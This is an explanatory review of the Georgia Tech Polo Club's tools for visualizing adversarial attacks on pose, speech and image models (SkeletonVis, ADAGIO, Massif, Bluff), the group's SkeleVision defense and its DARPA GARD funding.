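A good test of SkeletonVis would randomly assign people to see either the joint displays or only the videos and labels, then ask them to predict which corrections to the joints would restore the right label. The test should include benign clips with ordinary jitter, since Folke and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can make people doubt correct answers.

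### SkeleTricks

You and colleagues also criticize teaching tools that cover only a few attacks or models. The SkeletonVis demonstration has this limitation, since it shows one attack on one combination of models. *SkeleTricks*, a public tool by Dass, Park and colleagues in the Georgia Tech and Intel group, covers more attacks and appears to be a later version of SkeletonVis. Its documentation is undated and doesn't mention the earlier name, but the tool has the same purpose, and six of its nine creators also worked on SkeletonVis.

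SkeleTricks runs in a web browser, and anyone can reuse and modify its code under the MIT License. The source code has components named OverlapView, SeparateView, FrameView and DistributionView. The first two correspond to Comparison View and Split View. DistributionView has no obvious counterpart in the 2021 paper, and what it displays isn't documented.

The data folders are named after two kinds of attack, "patch" and "pgd". A patch attack changes only one region of the image, where the changes can be plainly visible, like a printed sticker. PGD, or projected gradient descent, alters the image over many steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit, which makes it a tougher test than the Fast Gradient Method.

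Both folder names also include the word "interpolated", which may mean that Dass and colleagues filled in joint positions for frames where the detector found none. If so, the skeletons would move more smoothly, but a user could mistake a filled-in position for a detected one. The folders appear to hold results computed in advance, so a user can explore the prepared clips but would need other software to attack a new video.

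## How SkeletonVis extends Chau's earlier attack visualizations

*SkeletonVis* cites Massif and Bluff, two earlier tools from Chau's group, as evidence that interactive displays can help people understand attacks. Both deal with image classifiers, while *SkeletonVis* deals with video. The group had already worked beyond images in 2018, when it built ADAGIO, a tool for attacking and defending a speech recognizer, but *SkeletonVis* doesn't mention it.

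### ADAGIO and speech

In ADAGIO, a user uploads a recording, and a model called DeepSpeech transcribes it. The user then types a different sentence, and the software adds faint noise over 100 steps to make the model output that sentence instead. This is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong output that the model should give. In the example in *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), the attack changes the last word of a sentence from "joanna" to "marissa". The user can compress the attacked recording to try to recover the original words, and can play any version to hear the difference.

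Compression might work as a defense because formats such as MP3 discard sounds that people barely hear, and the attack's noise is hidden among those sounds. Das and colleagues tested this with MP3 and AMR, a format designed for speech. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and made five attacked copies of each, 500 in total, with randomly chosen target phrases. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly.

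| Defense | Word error rate, benign audio | Word error rate, attacked audio | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.369 | 1.287 | 92.45% |
| AMR | 0.488 | 0.666 | 0% |
| MP3 | 0.400 | 0.780 | 0% |

The word error rate is the number of word edits needed to correct a transcription, divided by the number of words in the correct transcription. It can exceed 1 if the model adds words that nobody said.

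Both formats stopped every targeted attack, but neither brought the error rate back to its original level. Attacked recordings compressed with AMR still had nearly twice the error rate of uncompressed benign recordings. AMR also raised the error on benign recordings by about a third. One wrong word was enough for an attack to fail, so the noise may still have affected the model even though no attack succeeded.

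Das and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. They justified this by reporting that an adaptive attack was extremely slow and often found no solution. That was fair for the attack they had, but a faster method could change the result.

ADAGIO is more interactive than SkeletonVis in one way, because users can attack their own recordings, while SkeletonVis needs an attacked clip prepared in advance. But ADAGIO displays only waveforms and transcriptions, so users can see that the attack worked, but not what happened inside the model.

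### Neurons in Massif and Bluff

The two image tools, both from 2020, show what happens inside InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A "neuron" in these tools is a filter that the network applies across the whole image and that responds to a visual pattern. To help users recognize the pattern, the tools show an artificial image computed to activate the neuron as much as possible, along with pieces of real photographs that activate it strongly.

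*Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) divides a classifier's neurons into three groups. Suppressed neurons respond strongly to benign images but not to attacked ones, emphasized neurons do the reverse, and shared neurons respond to both. In the paper's example, a targeted version of the Fast Gradient Method makes the classifier label giant pandas as armadillos. One emphasized neuron responds to bumpy texture. Selecting it shows the neurons in the previous layer that influence it most: a shared neuron for black circles and emphasized neurons for spider legs, granular texture and a white dog's face. Massif also ranks neurons by how easily a weak attack can change them, so that developers can protect the most vulnerable ones first.

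Das, Park and colleagues (2020) returned to the panda and the armadillo in *Bluff*, using a stronger attack, PGD, at ten strengths. The strength $\epsilon$, which goes up to 0.5, limits the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, rather than limiting each pixel separately.

To decide which neurons to show, Bluff calculates an importance score for each neuron over a set of images $S$:

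$$I(S) = \operatorname*{median}_{i \in S} \; \max_{h,w} \; C_i[h,w]$$

Here $C_i[h,w]$ is the neuron's response at row $h$ and column $w$ of its output for image $i$. The maximum is the neuron's strongest response anywhere in an image, and the median summarizes those maximums across images. If a neuron's strongest responses to five panda photographs are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 30, its importance is 3. A mean would give 8.4, mostly because of one unusual photograph. If the importance rises to 7 for attacked panda photographs, the attack has excited the neuron by 4.

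The median has a drawback too. If an attack strongly excited a neuron in 40% of the images but didn't affect it in the rest, the median would stay within the neuron's normal range, and Bluff could miss the neuron.

In each layer, Bluff keeps the ten most important neurons for benign images of the original class, the ten most important for the target class, and the five most important for attacked images at each strength. It then draws nine layers as a graph. Green neurons are important only for the original class, blue ones only for the target class, orange ones for both, and red ones only for attacked images. Lines between neurons show how much signal passes from one layer to the next, again as a median over images.

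For the panda image, the graph shows that PGD excites a neuron that responds to brown birds. Das and colleagues suggest that this helps the attack because an armadillo is also small, round and brown. Neurons for scales, bumps and mesh then become more active, and the network classifies the image as an armadillo. In another example, the attack makes the classifier label a diamondback snake as a vine snake partly by exciting neurons for blue, although vine snakes are green.

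Their most interesting result is that weaker attacks used more red neurons than stronger ones. Among the most active 30% of neurons in each layer, the panda attack used 29 red neurons at the weaker setting and 8 at the stronger one. The counts were 28 and 9 for the snakes, and 42 and 16 for ambulances misread as street signs. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks depend on many unrelated features, a tactic they call "death by a thousand cuts".

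The pattern is consistent, but it rests on only three pairs of classes. Bluff also includes only images on which an attack succeeded. A weak attack probably succeeds on fewer and easier images, so part of the difference may come from comparing different sets of images. A neuron can also become very active without contributing to the wrong label. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete neurons and watch the effect, which would test whether those neurons contribute, much as restoring the benign ankle would test the ankle's role in SkeletonVis. They planned user studies for both tools but report none.

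### What changes with joints

SkeletonVis extends Chau's earlier attack visualizations from photographs to video, and from one model to two that run in sequence. It also shows joints instead of neurons. The first model outputs the joints, and the second takes them as input.

Joints are much easier to interpret than neurons. Anyone can look at a frame and see whether the marked ankle is on the person's ankle, but a neuron's activity has no correct position to check it against. A neuron's name, such as "brown bird", is a person's reading of an artificial image and some photographs. The name may be incomplete because, as the Bluff paper acknowledges, one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns.

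Joints also help a developer locate an error. If the joints are wrong, the pose detector has failed. If they are right but the label is wrong, the developer should check the action classifier or the confidence scores. Massif and Bluff have no intermediate output like this that a person can check directly.

However, SkeletonVis doesn't show which patterns in the altered pixels caused the detector to misplace the ankle, or how ST-GCN came to classify the new positions as an exercise with a ball. Massif and Bluff were built to answer questions like these. Bluff also summarizes more than 900 attacked images for a single class and lets users vary the attack's strength, whereas the SkeletonVis demonstration has one clip at one strength. A developer would want both kinds of display, using the joints to find the bad frames and the neurons to investigate them.

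The group later built part of this combination in *DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022), which displays the internal features of Faster R-CNN, the object detector on which Keypoint R-CNN is based. In one photograph of a kite, an attack makes the detector find many objects in the empty sky. Features in an early part of the network cluster around the kite in the benign image but are scattered across the attacked one. In another photograph, the detector still recognizes a train but puts the box in the wrong place. The fine-scale features look much the same in the benign and attacked versions, but the coarser features in the part of the network that proposes boxes differ more clearly.

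A display like this could show why a pose detector put its box in the wrong place, but DetectorDetective doesn't cover joints or explain the action classifier.

### Why the group studies attacks

Chau's interest in attacks goes back to ShapeShifter, a 2018 project with Intel that used printed, altered stop signs to fool an object detector. Chau told Georgia Tech in April 2020 that researchers had expected such detectors to be hard to attack, but ShapeShifter showed otherwise. Chau said the group studies weaknesses "to get into the mindset of the bad guy" and so develop better defenses.

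In the slides *Secure & Interpretable AI*, Chau suggests a related purpose for visualization by asking how anyone can know that a defense works when people often use AI models as black boxes. A third aim is wider access, and Chau's talk abstract, *Towards Secure and Interpretable AI*, presents ADAGIO as a way to let more people study attacks and experiment with them in real time. Nilaksh Das, who worked on ADAGIO, Massif, Bluff and SkeletonVis, organized a doctoral thesis around the same three aims of explaining attacks, defending against them and opening the field to more people, according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Nilaksh Das* (2022).

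### Coherence and the GARD program

The April 2020 announcement was about a new grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2019) had created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program because existing defenses protected only against specific attacks their designers had anticipated. Intel was the prime contractor for a four-year project with Georgia Tech, whose share was $1.3 million.

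The first phase aimed to improve object detection in images and videos by checking three kinds of coherence. Spatial coherence means that things are in sensible positions relative to one another. Chau's example of a failure is a picture full of people who float in the air and overlap in odd ways, which a person would find strange but a detector accepts. Temporal coherence means that things change sensibly over time, so an object that suddenly disappears and comes back would fail the check. Semantic coherence means that an object has the right parts. If a model labels something a bicycle, a second check might look for wheels. The group had already developed a method of this kind, UnMask, which laid the foundation for the GARD award, according to *Developing Robust Models, Algorithms, Databases and Tools* (2021), a Georgia Tech dissertation.

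These checks are meant to restrict the attacker. To hide a person from a detector, the attacker would also have to make the result look right in space, over time and in its details, which should be harder than only changing the label.

SkeletonVis's curve of average joint displacement resembles a temporal coherence check, because it rises when a joint suddenly jumps. Comparison View shows errors that would fail a spatial coherence check, such as an ankle far from its knee. *SkeletonVis* doesn't mention coherence, so this connection is an interpretation.

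Attacks on joint positions that keep bone lengths and movement natural could pass both spatial and temporal checks. This would be harder for an attacker who alters pixels, but these checks alone probably wouldn't stop a capable one.

SkeletonVis is likely linked to GARD, but none of the documents cited here states this. The papers on Massif and Bluff credit GARD by name, while *SkeletonVis* credits only DARPA agreement HR00112030001. Vellaichamy and colleagues cite the same number, also without naming the program. The code that Intel Labs and Georgia Tech released for GARD carries a different number, HR001119S0026, from DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*. A link is still likely because a call and the agreement that follows it can have separate numbers, and the institutions and dates fit.

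### Joints as a defense

The attack in SkeletonVis corrupts joints. In *SkeleVision*, Das, Peng and Chau (2022) tested whether learning about joints could also make a model harder to attack. They don't cite SkeletonVis or present their work as a result of it.

They used SiamRPN, a model that follows one person through a video. It receives a box around the person in the first frame and predicts a box in each later frame. For the experiment, they added a second output that locates 17 joints, and trained both outputs together by minimizing

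$$L = L_{\text{track}} + \lambda L_{\text{joints}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the joints matter in training. Both outputs depend on the same internal features, and Das and colleagues expected features useful for both tasks to be harder to attack. The tracker doesn't check its boxes against the joints afterward, so this isn't a coherence test.

They used a patch attack on the background, repeated for a set number of steps. ARMORY-CARLA, the first test set, has 20 realistic simulated videos of people walking. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, as a percentage of the total area they cover. The following results use a step size of 0.1 and a joint weight of 0.2, the settings that Das and colleagues found most reliable.

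| Attack steps | Tracking only | Tracking and joints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.45 | 69.59 |
| 10 | 48.25 | 51.88 |
| 100 | 26.57 | 28.16 |
| 1,000 | 20.54 | 21.05 |

Training with joints helps against a short attack, but most of the benefit disappears when the attack runs longer. After 1,000 steps, the four larger joint weights all did worse than tracking alone. The best weight still gained 0.51 points, but a difference that small could easily be noise. On the second test set, 38 real videos, the ordinary tracker's score rose by 0.48 points when the attack went from 100 to 200 steps, even though a longer attack shouldn't help the tracker.

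On the real videos, joint training raised overlap after 100 steps from 44.92 to 52.45, but it slightly reduced the score when there was no attack. The design also needs careful tuning. When Das and colleagues made the joint-finding part deeper but kept the weight at 0.2, the simulated-video score after 10 steps fell to 45.28, below the ordinary tracker's. They also compared the weights on the same videos they used to report the results, which probably makes the best weight look somewhat better than it is.

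A larger gain came from redesigning the network. *Robust Principles* (2023), also from the group, compared image classifiers with different depths, widths and building blocks, each trained from scratch on attacked images. Redesigning one common network raised its ImageNet accuracy from 63.87% to 70.17% on benign images, and from 34.96% to 44.14% under a demanding set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255.

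Neither SkeleVision nor *Robust Principles* reports using an attack visualization to find its defense. The first began with a hypothesis about shared features, and the second compared many designs by experiment. ADAGIO's compression defense likewise came from earlier work on images. Chau's argument that understanding attacks leads to better defenses may still be right, but these projects offer little direct evidence that the visualizations helped produce better defenses.

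### The group's recent work

The Polo Club's project list, with news up to November 2025, shows that the group still works on both attacks and interpretability. Its newer attack research has moved from flat images to three-dimensional scenes. RenderBender, a survey accepted at a major AI conference in 2025, covers attacks that use differentiable rendering. With this technique, an attacker can calculate how changing an object's shape, surface or lighting would alter the pixels, and so modify the scene instead of the finished image. Undream combines the technique with photorealistic simulation. Another 2025 project attacks 3D Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs.

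In interpretability, ConceptAttention (2025) shows where a chosen concept appears in an AI-generated image, and Interpretation Meets Safety (2025) surveys how interpreting AI models relates to making them safe. Other work covers large language models, such as a measure of how much additional training weakens their safety.

No project added since SkeleVision mentions skeletons or action recognition in its title or description. Park, Wang and Das, who worked on Massif, Bluff and SkeletonVis as students, have since moved to Stripe, OpenAI and Amazon.
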